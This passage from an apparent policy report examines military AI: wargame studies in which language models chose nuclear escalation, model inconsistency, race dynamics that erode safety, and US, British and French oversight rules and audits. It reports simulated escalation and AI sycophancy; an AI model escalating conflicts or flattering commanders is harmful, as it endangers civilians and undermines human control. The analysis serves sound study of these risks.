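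The country making the decision affected the nuclear share more than the wording did. Averaged across models, the share was 31% for North Korea and 10% for the United States. Some of this gap may reflect real differences in strategy, since the models often mentioned a country's actual policies. Sentences about a threat to the state's survival and a possible nuclear strike raised the share by up to eight percentage points, and the rise was statistically significant for three of the eight models.

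All five answers were the same for only 43% of the escalation prompts. For 24%, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The 43% figure may sound worse than it is, because small inconsistencies add up over five runs. If a model gave its usual answer 84% of the time on every prompt, all five answers would match on about 43% of prompts. But at least four would match on about 83%, and the actual figure was 67%. The inconsistency therefore seems to be concentrated in certain scenarios, where a single answer is a poor guide to the model's next one.

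### How much weight the experiments can bear

Payne's figure of 95% is a percentage of games, while the benchmark's figure of under 2% is a percentage of decisions. An average game in Payne's study had about 16 turns, or 31 decisions counting both sides. If each decision had an independent 2% chance of nuclear use, there would be a 47% chance of at least one use in a game. Payne's models were still more aggressive than that, but part of the gap between the two figures comes from counting games instead of decisions.

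The design of a game also affects how its players behave. Payne's scoring gave territory to the side that escalated further, so a model that made concessions was likely to lose. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026), by two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, reports on a game in which the models had no set goal and described their own moves instead of choosing from a list. The models played two invented nuclear powers with a border dispute and avoided war, even when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the models began using nuclear weapons.

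League and Dawson ran each version only a few times and say they cannot tell whether the goals or the free choice of moves explains why their results differ from Payne's. They say the most urgent experiment is to run one model a few hundred times, which could separate the two explanations. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* also describes AI-run games with milder results, in which nuclear use was usually limited and most conflicts ended in stalemate, a pause or bargaining.

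Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, offer another explanation. Models learn from published writing about nuclear strategy, which contains much more about threats and resolve than about how to accept a limited defeat. Governments also exaggerate in public how willing they are to use nuclear weapons, because deterrence depends on others believing them. If Panda and Reddie are right, the problem would persist outside games, though nobody has tested this directly.

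Small changes to a model's instructions or settings can greatly affect how much it escalates. Elbaum and Panter (2025), in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, repeated part of Rivera and colleagues' experiment with a small model from the French company Mistral. When they told it to think about ways to de-escalate before acting, its average escalation score fell by 57%. Reducing the randomness of its output cut the score by 48%. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their result shows that users can make a model escalate less, but it also suggests that a careless prompt could make one escalate more. They tested only one model and did not measure whether the simulated countries that escalated less achieved their aims.

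Role-play is a further problem because the models may treat a crisis as a story that needs a dramatic ending, or repeat patterns from their training data. In League and Dawson's Napoleonic wargames, France invaded Russia in 1812 whatever the state of the game.

Researchers also have very little human behaviour to compare with these results. Neither Payne nor Jensen and colleagues had people play the same scenarios. Human experts might disagree with one another, or change their own answers, as often as the models did. Without human players, Payne's study cannot support a New York Post headline that called AI models more willing than humans to start a nuclear war, a claim that AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) describes as accurate. Lamparth and colleagues did include people, but they tested older models in one crisis without nuclear options.

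For these reasons, we cannot estimate from the experiments how likely an AI adviser is to cause a war. The inconsistency is still a good reason for caution about using one. In a crisis, a tired officer might ask a model once and receive a recommendation for a nuclear threat, without knowing that the next four answers would have recommended restraint. Asking several times and showing every answer would be a simple precaution, but it would not reveal a bias that affects all the answers. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale.

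### Could AI calm a crisis?

Supporters of military AI can argue that it would reduce several of these dangers. Faster analysis can give leaders more time to think before they act. If software finds the relevant satellite images in two minutes instead of ten, leaders gain eight minutes. In 1980, a program that automatically compared every warning with the original sensor data might have removed the false warnings from the screens before any bomber crew started its engines.

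Software also does not panic. Stress probably contributed to the false altitude reports on the USS *Vincennes*, while the ship's computer had the correct altitude. But fear can make people careful. Payne suggests that intense fear influenced how Kennedy and Khrushchev responded in 1962, and that a model that reasons about nuclear war in the abstract may lack this restraint.

Uncrewed weapons could also give leaders less reason to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone. President Trump called off a planned retaliatory strike, saying that the deaths of about 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. He might have found it harder to hold back if a pilot had died. But a government may send drones to places where it would not risk a pilot, which could lead to more incidents.

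Better warning systems have a similar trade-off. AI could reduce the number of false alarms, but automation bias could make leaders more likely to act on each one. If AI cut serious false alarms from 100 a year to ten, the risk would fall unless leaders became at least ten times as likely to act on each alarm. Nobody has published evidence on which effect would be larger, so the claim that AI would calm crises is no better tested than the claim that it would inflame them.

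### Automated threats

Some strategists argue that a threat can deter better when people have less control over it. An attacker might hope that a leader who had already lost the country's cities would see no point in killing millions of people in return. A machine that retaliates automatically removes that hope. Payne cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible for this reason.

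The Soviet Perimeter system, which could launch a retaliatory strike if the leadership was cut off, is the closest real example of automated retaliation. The Soviet Union kept it secret, so it could hardly deter anyone who did not know about it. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on Perimeter, later said that it was partly meant to restrain Soviet leaders. If they were sure that retaliation would follow a real attack, they could wait out a doubtful warning instead of launching at once. This is a serious argument that some automation could have made a false alarm less dangerous.

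Nuclear threats usually failed to make the opponent back down in Payne's games. Across 268 nuclear-level actions, the opponent reduced its own escalation on the next turn only 25% of the time. Once a model had crossed the nuclear-use threshold, this fell to 18%, or 14% by the count in the study's appendix. Because both sides were language models, the results are little evidence of how a human leader would respond to an automatic system.

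Even if automated threats deter attacks, a system that can retaliate by itself could also launch by mistake. It makes nuclear war less likely only if it lowers the yearly chance of a deliberate attack by more than the chance of a false launch that it adds. For example, if it cut the chance of an attack from 0.2% to 0.1% a year, the chance of a false launch would have to be below 0.1% a year. By the rule of three, showing this from experience alone, with 95% confidence, would take about 3,000 years of operation without a false launch.

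## The argument that moving slowly is the greater danger

Most of the dangers described so far come from using AI too soon or too carelessly, but waiting is also dangerous if a war starts while a useful system is still in testing. In a January 2026 speech, Defense Secretary Hegseth called military AI a race in which the risks of moving too slowly outweigh "the impacts of imperfect alignment", according to NPR.

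The argument has three premises.

1. Rival states are fielding military AI.
2. Falling behind them invites an attack, or defeat if war comes.
3. Testing and oversight take time.

If all three are true, delay could kill more people than the faults that oversight would have caught. Some scholars agree with Hegseth about which risk is larger. Michael Horowitz, Lauren Kahn and Laura Resnick Samotin, who later ran the West Point experiment, wrote in Foreign Affairs in 2022 that the United States has more to fear from moving too slowly than too fast (the Atlantic Council reproduces the passage). Ruzic (2026) makes a more detailed case in *Constraint Breeds Lethality*, arguing that Russia and China get useful weapons to their troops sooner because they tolerate failures that Western procurement tries to rule out in advance.

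### What rivals are fielding

Ruzic's main example is the Russian Lancet, a small drone that loiters over an area and then dives onto a target. Open-source trackers counted about 2,800 Lancet strikes by mid-2024, and Russia claimed a hit rate of 77.7%. A Lancet costs at most $35,000, so at one drone per strike, those strikes cost less than $100 million, roughly the price of three American MQ-9 Reaper drones. When operators report a problem such as short range, the manufacturer's engineers respond within weeks. But outsiders cannot check how often Lancets fail, and low prices and quick fixes may explain more of their success than AI does.

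*China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related purchasing requests that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Most involved small budgets and short deadlines, often three to six months. One sought software to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. In January 2026 a Chinese military institution tested drone swarms, and state television showed one soldier supervising about 200 drones, according to Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China's military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026). The first premise is clearly true, although the requests don't show that China has working weapons and the televised test doesn't show how a swarm copes with jamming.

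The United States is not necessarily behind. Defense News cites one analyst who thinks China may lead in AI for drone swarms, but it also quotes Sophie Wushuang Yi of Tsinghua University, who says Chinese academics write openly that China cannot currently close the overall gap. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) credits Claude and Maven with the roughly 1,000 targets of the first day in Iran, which does not suggest that the United States is adopting military AI slowly.

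"Race" may also be the wrong word. *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021) cites a common definition of an arms race, in which military spending grows by more than 10% a year, compared with a normal 4–5%. Paul Scharre, in an interview with Rodriguez, put AI at roughly 1% of the US defence budget. That looks too low for 2027, since the $58.5 billion request for AI-related investment would be 1% of a $5.85 trillion budget, but the two figures may count different things. Scharre prefers the term "adoption competition", meaning a competition over which military can learn to use the technology well. Reliability would help a country win such a competition.

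### Chinese writers' own doubts

*China's Military AI Roadblocks* (Bresnick, 2024) reviews 59 Chinese journal articles from 2020 to 2022 by military officers, defence engineers and academics. Most of these experts thought the United States was ahead. Many worried that AI systems they could not explain or control might start or escalate a war, kill civilians or fire on their own side. They also complained about China's weak testing standards and its shortage of combat data, since the country has not fought a war in over four decades. Some naval authors said some military data still existed only on paper.

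Bresnick warns that the writers may not have known about secret programmes and that censorship may have shaped what they published. More recent articles in PLA Daily, the military's official newspaper, express concerns similar to the writers'. In *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, Lim (2026) counted 45 articles in 2018 that insisted on the human commander's final authority over AI, and 153 in 2025. Coverage of AI grew almost as fast, so these articles rose only from about 4.7% to 6.1% of all AI articles. In *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*, Liu describes a PLA Daily article that called AI's tendency to agree with users a "severe threat".

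Lim also thinks Xi Jinping's purges of senior officers give those who remain a reason to exaggerate their units' readiness. Decision-support software that relies on their reports would then produce bad recommendations, although the problem would affect image recognition much less.

China may press ahead despite these doubts. The writers Bresnick studied still favoured developing the technology. Ruzic describes two PLA Daily articles by Wang Ronghui, from 2023 and 2025, which he reads as treating the time Western forces spend on human review and certification as an opening to exploit. The doubts do suggest that China's new systems may work less well than American planners fear.

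### The security dilemma

The second premise, that falling behind invites attack or defeat, is plausible for a war like the one in Ukraine, where each side keeps adapting to the other's drones. But pulling ahead can also be dangerous because it can create a security dilemma. One state arms to protect itself, a rival feels less safe and arms in response, and both may end up less secure even if neither wanted a war. Probasco and colleagues found many Chinese requests for technology to detect American ships and submarines and to counter American space systems. American planners could treat these requests as a reason to speed up even if Chinese planners considered the technology defensive.

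Software makes the dilemma worse because it is hard to inspect. Fujimoto and Benz point out that nuclear inspectors can take physical measurements, and that AI has no equivalent. A government that cannot tell how good a rival's software is may prepare for the worst.

The effect could be most dangerous with nuclear weapons. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz (2026) argues that states are less likely to take dangerous risks with AI when they are confident they could retaliate after a nuclear attack. If American AI became good enough at finding submarines and mobile missiles, a rival might lose that confidence and rely on immature software to launch faster. Horowitz acknowledges that there is too little evidence to test this yet.

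He also describes "hype periods" early in a technology's life, when people think it works better than it does. During these periods, leaders will overestimate what they lose by waiting.

### How much time oversight takes

Ruzic writes that Western defence programmes typically take five to ten years from concept to deployment. Oversight accounts for only part of that time, which also includes writing requirements, signing contracts and building the weapon. CSET calls one security review, the Authorization to Operate, a major barrier to delivering systems quickly. In his strategy, Hegseth blames delays on testing and on contracting, hiring and data-sharing rules. None of these sources measures how much of the delay comes from testing.

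Some delay may come from having too few reviewers. NPR reports that by February 2026 the Pentagon had filled only three of the ten posts in its Responsible AI Division and was unlikely to fill the others.

Whether a review is worth the wait depends on how long the system will stay useful. Suppose the system has a useful life of *T*, the review takes *d*, and a war is equally likely to come at any time in that period. Without the review, troops have the system for the whole of *T*. With it, they have a better system for *T* − *d*. The review is worthwhile if it makes the system more valuable in war by a proportion greater than

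*d* ÷ (*T* − *d*).

| Useful life | Time for review | Improvement needed to justify the wait |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 3 months | 5% |
| 5 years | 3 years | 150% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 100% |
| 6 months | 1 month | 20% |

If a drone will serve for five years, even a slight improvement from a three-month review is enough to justify the delay. The case for speed is much stronger for commercial AI models, which developers replace every few months. Even then, troops can usually keep using the previous version during the review, so they go without only the new version's improvements. The formula leaves out the possibility that falling behind makes war more likely, which would favour speed, and the risk of accidents in peacetime, which would favour review.

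### What failures cost

A fault can kill a force's own people and its allies, as in the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. Ruzic concedes that the West's slower approach preserves public legitimacy and helps allied forces work together.

Failures also damage trust. Some of the Chinese experts in Bresnick's study pointed out that soldiers will use an unreliable system badly or not at all. Horowitz describes "trust gaps", in which a technology is better than its users believe. The Israeli military personnel in *Black Box Warfare* were already reluctant to approve strikes on a machine's recommendation. An early fatal error could therefore delay adoption by more than the months that testing would have taken.

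### Less testing or faster testing?

Those who favour speed mostly want to test faster without testing less. Horowitz, Kahn and Samotin divide technology development into invention, incubation and implementation. They see little harm in rushing the first two, but want the military to address safety thoroughly in the third, when it puts the system to use. In a statement to the Senate, Michèle Flournoy, a former senior Pentagon official, warned against falling behind but also called for stronger guardrails, more technical staff and new ways to test AI. Ruzic wants more trials on real battlefields, with ethical checks before rapid prototyping. The Carnegie Endowment urges the Pentagon to accept more operational risk, but also to reward people for candid feedback.

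Hegseth's strategy goes further because it lets officials waive testing requirements that are not in statute. The Department of War plans continuous field experiments with feedback "within days not years", which is a form of testing. But its published strategy requires statistics on deployment speed, use and "mission impact", and not on errors. A programme manager judged mainly on speed has little reason to look for faults. The administration has since become somewhat more careful about AI in general. *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (Klare, 2026) describes two directives from June that signal more caution while still seeking faster adoption.

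More money can shorten testing without weakening it. For example, ten teams could run the 3,000 failure-free trials needed to rule out a failure rate above 0.1% in a tenth of the time one team would take. Adding teams helps less with faults that appear only after months of use, or when an enemy adapts.

### A model of a race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a mathematical model to show how competition can make people cut corners. The model was designed for a race to build the first very powerful AI, but it also fits other races where finishing first brings a large advantage.

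Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety from 0 to 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner chose a safety of 0.7, it has a 70% chance of success and a 30% chance of causing a disaster, which is equally bad for every team. Enmity, *e*, measures how much the teams mind losing. At 0 they do not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster. Each team chooses the safety level that is best for it, given what the others do.

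Take two teams with *µ* = 2 and *e* = 1, so that each team cares only about winning without a disaster.

Suppose first that neither team knows either team's capability, including its own. Both teams choose complete safety, and each has a 50% chance of winning. If one cut its safety to 0.9, its chance of winning would rise to about 55%, but its chance of winning without a disaster would fall to about 49%. Neither team has a reason to cut safety, so the risk of disaster is zero.

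If each team knows only its own capability, its best choice is a safety level of half that number. A team with a capability of 0.5 knows it is probably behind, so it takes more risk and chooses a safety level of 0.25. A team with a capability close to 2 is very careful. Averaged over all possible pairs of teams, the risk of disaster is one in three.

Now suppose both capabilities are public, and the leader has 1.2 to its rival's 1.0. If the leader chose complete safety, its score would be 0.2, and the rival could win by cutting its own safety to just under 0.8. Each would then keep cutting safety to get ahead until the leader's reached 0.2. At that point the rival could catch up only by dropping to zero, which would guarantee a disaster. The leader wins, with an 80% chance of causing a disaster. A lead of 1 or more would have let it stay completely safe. Averaged over all pairs of capabilities,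 the risk is about 42%.

The formulas in Armstrong and colleagues also give the risk when teams are less hostile and when there are more teams, again with *µ* = 2.

| Teams and enmity | No capabilities known | Each knows its own | All capabilities public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

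Less enmity between teams makes the race safer, and in these examples adding teams makes it more dangerous. Knowing more about capabilities also raises the danger, because a team that learns it is behind, or only just ahead, has a reason to skimp on safety.

Even within the model, making all capabilities public sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, *e* = 0.5 and *µ* = 0.5, the risk is 67%, compared with 78% when each team knows only its own capability. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Emery, Park and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, also shows that the model's general result, that this raises the risk, depends on the smallest lead being enough to win. When luck matters more, publishing capabilities often makes the race safer, since teams that discover a wide gap between them compete less fiercely.

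Military AI is probably closer to this second kind of race, because a slightly better targeting program does not decide a war. The original model may be too optimistic in another respect. In that model, a disaster hurts the winner as much as anyone else, which is not true of most wrongful strikes.

The information in both models is about each team's capability as a competitor. At most, the awkward result justifies keeping secret how well a new drone swarm performs, not hiding testing standards or the findings of an accident inquiry. If one navy publishes the cause of an accident with an autonomous boat, its rival can fix the same fault without either having to slow down. A government that knows its rival tests carefully may also feel less pressure to skip its own tests.

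The two kinds of information can overlap. A full accident report might reveal how advanced a weapon is, and if Ruzic reads Wang correctly, an enemy could plan attacks around known review times. A government would therefore have to leave those details out.

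## National controls: legal review, testing, legislatures and suppliers

Whether oversight is worth the delay it causes depends partly on what problems it can catch. Government lawyers and senior officials usually examine a new weapon first, followed by testers. Auditors, legislators, judges and reporters tend to see it later, if at all. The company that built the software may also limit how customers use it.

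### Legal weapons review

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires member states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. This check, called a legal weapons review, covers weapons a state buys as well as those it develops. More than 170 states have joined the treaty. The United States has not, but the Pentagon has required its own legal reviews since 1974.

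Each state decides who reviews whether new weapons are lawful. In the United States, military lawyers review the weapons their service wants to acquire. Sweden uses a delegation that includes medical and technical specialists as well as lawyers. The reviewers ask whether a treaty bans the weapon, whether it causes unnecessary suffering, and whether troops can direct it at a military target and limit its effects.

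Legal reviewers of an autonomous weapon need to know how well it can tell targets from civilians in the places where troops will use it. If trials showed that a drone often mistook buses for troop carriers, the reviewers could approve it for open desert and forbid its use in towns. But the trial results usually come from the team seeking approval for the weapon, and a lawyer may not be able to tell whether the trials were realistic.

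A review also cannot prevent the misuse of a lawful weapon. The Tomahawk missiles that hit the school at Minab would pass any ordinary legal review, because the mistake was in a target database. Lawyers disagree about whether Article 36 covers such databases and the software that reads them. The article applies to any new "weapon, means or method of warfare", and some lawyers argue that this includes a program whose recommendations commanders regularly act on.

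Only about 20 states are known to have a regular procedure for reviewing weapons, and hardly any publish the results, which Article 36 does not require them to do. Outsiders therefore can't tell how often a review has led a government to reject or restrict a weapon, or whether some governments do reviews at all.

Legal reviews can also fall behind software updates. If a supplier releases a new version every month and a full review takes three months, troops may be using April's version by the time the lawyers approve January's. An army could freeze the software, which would also stop improvements, or repeat the review after every change, which would take too many lawyers. A compromise is to decide in advance which changes require a new review, such as a new type of target or terrain. This works less well for trained models, because a small update can have effects that its developers did not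 expect.

### The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons

The main US rules for autonomous weapons are in Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012 and revised in the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). The directive does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) explains that some weapons need two rounds of senior approval on top of the usual legal review. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the Pentagon's heads of policy and research must approve the weapon before formal development. The vice chairman and the heads of policy and acquisition must then approve it before troops receive it.

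These officials answer to the Defense Secretary and the President, not to the programme's manager. They can therefore refuse a weapon that its developers want, but they are unlikely to be much of a check on a policy set by the Secretary or the President.

The directive also requires that a weapon work against an enemy who adapts to it. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for further instructions, which limits how much damage a faulty weapon can do before someone notices. If machine learning changes how the weapon operates, testers must evaluate it again.

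Many systems escape senior approval, and some fall outside the directive altogether.

| System | Does the directive apply? | Does it need senior approval? |
|---|---|---|
| A drone that searches an area and attacks vehicles it selects itself | Yes | Yes |
| A ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles while a sailor supervises | Yes | No, because of an exemption for local defence |
| A guided missile that follows a target chosen by its operator | Yes | No, if it cannot also select targets itself |
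| An autonomous cyber tool | No | No |
| Software that recommends targets to a commander | Probably not, because it is not itself a weapon | No |

The gap in the last row matters most because it covers the kind of software that armed forces have used most widely in recent wars. Exempting missile defence from senior approval is easier to justify because crews have so little time to react, but the exemption would also cover a system like Patriot, which shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003.

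The Deputy Defense Secretary can waive senior approval in cases of "urgent military need". The public does not know how often this happens, or how many weapons have passed or failed review. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that a Pentagon spokesperson declined to comment on any individual weapon. The Congressional Research Service notes that senior officials have not publicly confirmed whether the United States has developed lethal autonomous weapons.

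Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) accepts that the directive shows the Pentagon is serious about having rules, but calls it an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks. Patel objects that the directive does not address who would be accountable if an autonomous weapon caused damage that violated the law of war.

The directive explicitly provides for weapons that attack without further human action once a commander has launched them, but officials sometimes describe it as stricter. In June 2026, a Pentagon official told NOTUS that under the directive "a human operator has always been in the loop" (*The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*).

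In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), President Trump ordered Hegseth on 5 June 2026 to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. The update was still pending in late July, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the directive's definitions needed only modest changes. The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised text since, so the 2023 version is the latest that outsiders can examine.

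Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, worried that a hurried revision would endanger American troops and allies. In a letter to Hegseth a week after the order, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if it shortened testing or limited commanders' judgment. Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the previous update as a Pentagon official, was less concerned. He told NOTUS that he trusted the military to want reliable weapons, but thought Congress should write the central role of human judgment into law.

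### Testing and internal audit

Operational testing means trying a weapon in realistic conditions with the troops who will use it. The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees these trials and reports to Congress and the Defense Secretary. The armed services run most of the trials themselves, so the office's value depends on staff who can spot an unrealistic test or a missing result.

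In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the office to shrink to 46 people. It had 173 weapon programmes on its oversight list that year, nearly four for every employee, including administrators. The GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the cuts had reduced the office's ability to oversee programmes. Staff told the auditors that they had been assigned more programmes or ones outside their expertise, and that weapons were more likely to reach troops with undocumented faults. The office also lost access to some test data for about two months when work on a support contract stopped.

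The staff feared that the armed services could avoid some tests by using the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for buying weapons. The GAO reported this concern but did not say that it had happened. It also found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes. The office may shrink further, because the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*).

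Even a fully staffed test office can miss rare failures, for the statistical reasons explained earlier. Auditors instead check whether the people running a programme follow their own rules. In October 2026 the GAO published a second report, GAO-27-107837, on six principles for responsible AI that the Pentagon adopted in 2021. The principles call for verification and real-time monitoring, among other things.

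The GAO surveyed one official from each of ten AI projects, including some that identify targets. Six had found risks in operational use, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor their systems. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the principles, according to NPR. Most projects had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles, and some were still at an early stage. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the principles come from a memo and are not binding instructions.

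Ten projects out of more than 300 are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if the GAO had picked them at random, a result of three out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

The findings about the Pentagon's central AI oversight are firmer because they do not depend on a sample. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 actions in the department's plan for responsible AI were incomplete as of April, almost four years after the plan was adopted. The Responsible AI Division had filled three of its ten posts by February. A council meant to coordinate the work did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials said other priorities had kept the division from organising meetings.

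The GAO recommended that the Pentagon deal with the staff shortage and give the council a formal charter. The Pentagon agreed, but NPR reports that it had done neither by 22 October. Auditors can publish the problems they find, but they cannot order anyone to fix them or stop a system from being used.

### Britain and France

Britain makes named people responsible for AI in each part of its defence ministry. Under a 2024 policy, 17 organisations, from the Army to the company that builds nuclear warheads, each appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer. Every year these officers submit a statement on how their organisation manages AI, backed by evidence that auditors can check. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) summarises the first round of statements for the public.

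According to the report, the work is at a "formative stage". All the statements named a shortage of qualified people as the most significant challenge. Some organisations may not know enough about AI to judge what suppliers offer them, and contract terms are inconsistent. It is useful for a government to admit such weaknesses in public, and officers who must sign a statement have a reason to look for them.

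The British system is weaker as a check on particular weapons. The senior officers do not test or certify anything, and they are expected to promote the use of AI as well as govern it. Most risks are managed at the lowest appropriate level, though novel or contentious uses may need a minister's approval. The report says that governance matches the level of AI activity, but it gives no figures for systems, incidents or rejected projects that would let readers check this.

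France has concentrated on outside advice. In 2020 its armed forces minister created a defence ethics committee with civilian and military members. In 2021 the committee published an opinion that rejected fully autonomous lethal weapons but accepted weapons that can make some decisions within limits set by commanders. The public can therefore read the reasoning behind French policy. But the committee only gives advice, and an opinion on a class of weapons does not establish whether a particular weapon stays within the limits.

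Britain also has an ethics panel, which includes critics of military AI and had met ten times by October 2025. Both countries are more open than the United States about policy, but not about how well their targeting software performs, since neither publishes error rates for it.

### What Congress has required and proposed

Congress has used recent annual defence authorisation acts to demand information about military AI. Three of them include requirements related to Directive 3000.09. For example, the 2024 act requires the Pentagon to tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days, and the 2025 act requires a yearly report, until 2029, on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

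The 2026 act added a requirement that the Pentagon notify the committees in writing within 30 days of issuing a waiver, as Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026) explain in *The NDAA*. The notice must include a description of the weapon, the reason for the waiver and the waiver's duration. It must be unclassified, although the Pentagon can put details in a classified annex. If the committees publish these notices, outsiders could count the waivers for the first time. But Congress learns of a waiver only after the Pentagon issues it, and possibly after troops have used the weapon.

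The 2026 act also requires the Pentagon to create a standard method for assessing its AI models that would cover decision-support software as well as weapons. The Pentagon has until June 2027 to design the method and until January 2028 to assess its major systems. Given how quickly Hegseth wants to field new models, troops could by then be using models several generations newer than today's.

A system counts as major only if it has at least 500 users a year. Maven easily qualifies. Basumallik and colleagues warn that some of the most powerful systems may have only a few users and could go unassessed. For example, a small special forces unit might use such a system to choose targets.

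In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved much more detailed rules as part of its draft of the 2027 act. According to Liang, they would:

- put the directive's review process into law, so that a Defense Secretary could no longer abolish it alone;
- require autonomous weapons and military AI to let operators supervise them, intervene and take manual control;
- require systems to keep records of the data and logic behind each choice of target;
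- create a store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses;
- ban the use of AI to decide to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The records and incident reports could help most with the problems described earlier. After a strike like the one at Minab, investigators could check whether software had proposed the target and which database entry it had used. An engineer could learn of a near miss in another unit before the same fault killed anyone. Recording a trained model's "logic" is harder, because there is no reliable way to extract it yet. A system could still record the model's version, its inputs, its confidence score and what the reviewer saw.

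In its text, the committee tells the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and largely supports autonomous weapons. It left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing targets for nuclear weapons. It also relies on the shrinking test office to make sure AI systems work in realistic conditions.

The House committee's version mostly required the Pentagon to update its own policy. A draft from a House Armed Services Committee panel included a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. One argument for leaving the details to the Pentagon is that laws are slow to change. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, told NOTUS that a policy on AI can be outdated in six months. That is a good reason to keep technical thresholds out of a statute, but a weak reason to leave out a duty to keep records or report accidents, which would make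 sense for any model.

On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released what it called negotiated language for the act. The House released its own text the same day, and Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two texts still differed. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) has a section on deputy directors for the test office, whose posts the 2025 reorganisation eliminated. The Senate committee's rules on AI will bind the Pentagon only if they are in the text that both chambers pass and the President signs.

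Hearings let members of Congress raise problems without waiting for a law. According to Oliverio, witnesses at the 16 September hearing on AI targeting warned that people have less time to intervene as AI takes a larger part in identifying and recommending targets. Directive 3000.09 probably does not cover the software they were warning about. A hearing can publicise this gap, but closing it takes legislation or a change of policy.

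### The 2024 memorandum and its replacement

Until June 2026, the broadest US rules on national security AI came from President Biden's *National Security Memorandum on Advancing the United States' Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), also called NSM-25. It required agencies to list their high-impact AI systems every year. Officials who oversaw AI had to report annually to the heads of their agencies and publish as much of these reports as practicable. Patel thought agencies could also publish unclassified summaries of the lists.

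Trump's memorandum of 5 June rescinded NSM-25 and the guidance based on it. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) called NSM-25 outdated and said it had burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates".

The new memorandum gives officials 90 days to write another policy for AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements. It says this policy should be as consistent as appropriate with the rules for civilian agencies, which include a yearly inventory. The inventories could therefore return in some form, but the memorandum does not require them. It also provides for a classified annex, so the public cannot read all of the new rules.

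The privacy group EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only "pays lip service" to constitutional rights. Klare sees the memorandum as a sign of a more cautious approach. Parts of the text support each view. It requires agencies to adopt only AI that is reliable and controllable, and orders common methods for testing it. But it makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance and creates no new outside body to check them.

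### Deeks's remedies and Patel's objections

According to Patel's review of Ashley Deeks's book, Deeks observes that only the executive branch has imposed substantive rules on its own use of national security AI. This arrangement is weak because a new president could cancel the rules with a signature, as the fate of the 2024 memorandum shows. Deeks's main remedy is a framework statute that would limit high-risk uses, require the government to report them, ban AI in nuclear command and control, and create a joint committee of Congress on AI.

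Deeks would base the reporting on the rules for covert action, operations in which the United States hides its role. The President must approve each operation in a written "finding" and report it to the intelligence committees. In exceptional cases, the President can limit the report to eight congressional leaders. The committees cannot veto an operation, but they can question officials and refuse to fund it. She would also require prompt notice of certain AI decisions, similar to the notice required by the War Powers Resolution, which gives a president 48 hours to report sending forces into hostilities.

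Patel agrees that such reports would be an improvement, but she doubts that the model fits. A covert operation is a distinct event that someone has to approve, while a targeting system may run all day and produce thousands of results. It is not obvious which of those results Congress should hear about. If the Pentagon reported every target on a day with 1,000, a congressional aide spending five minutes on each would need about 83 hours to read the reports.

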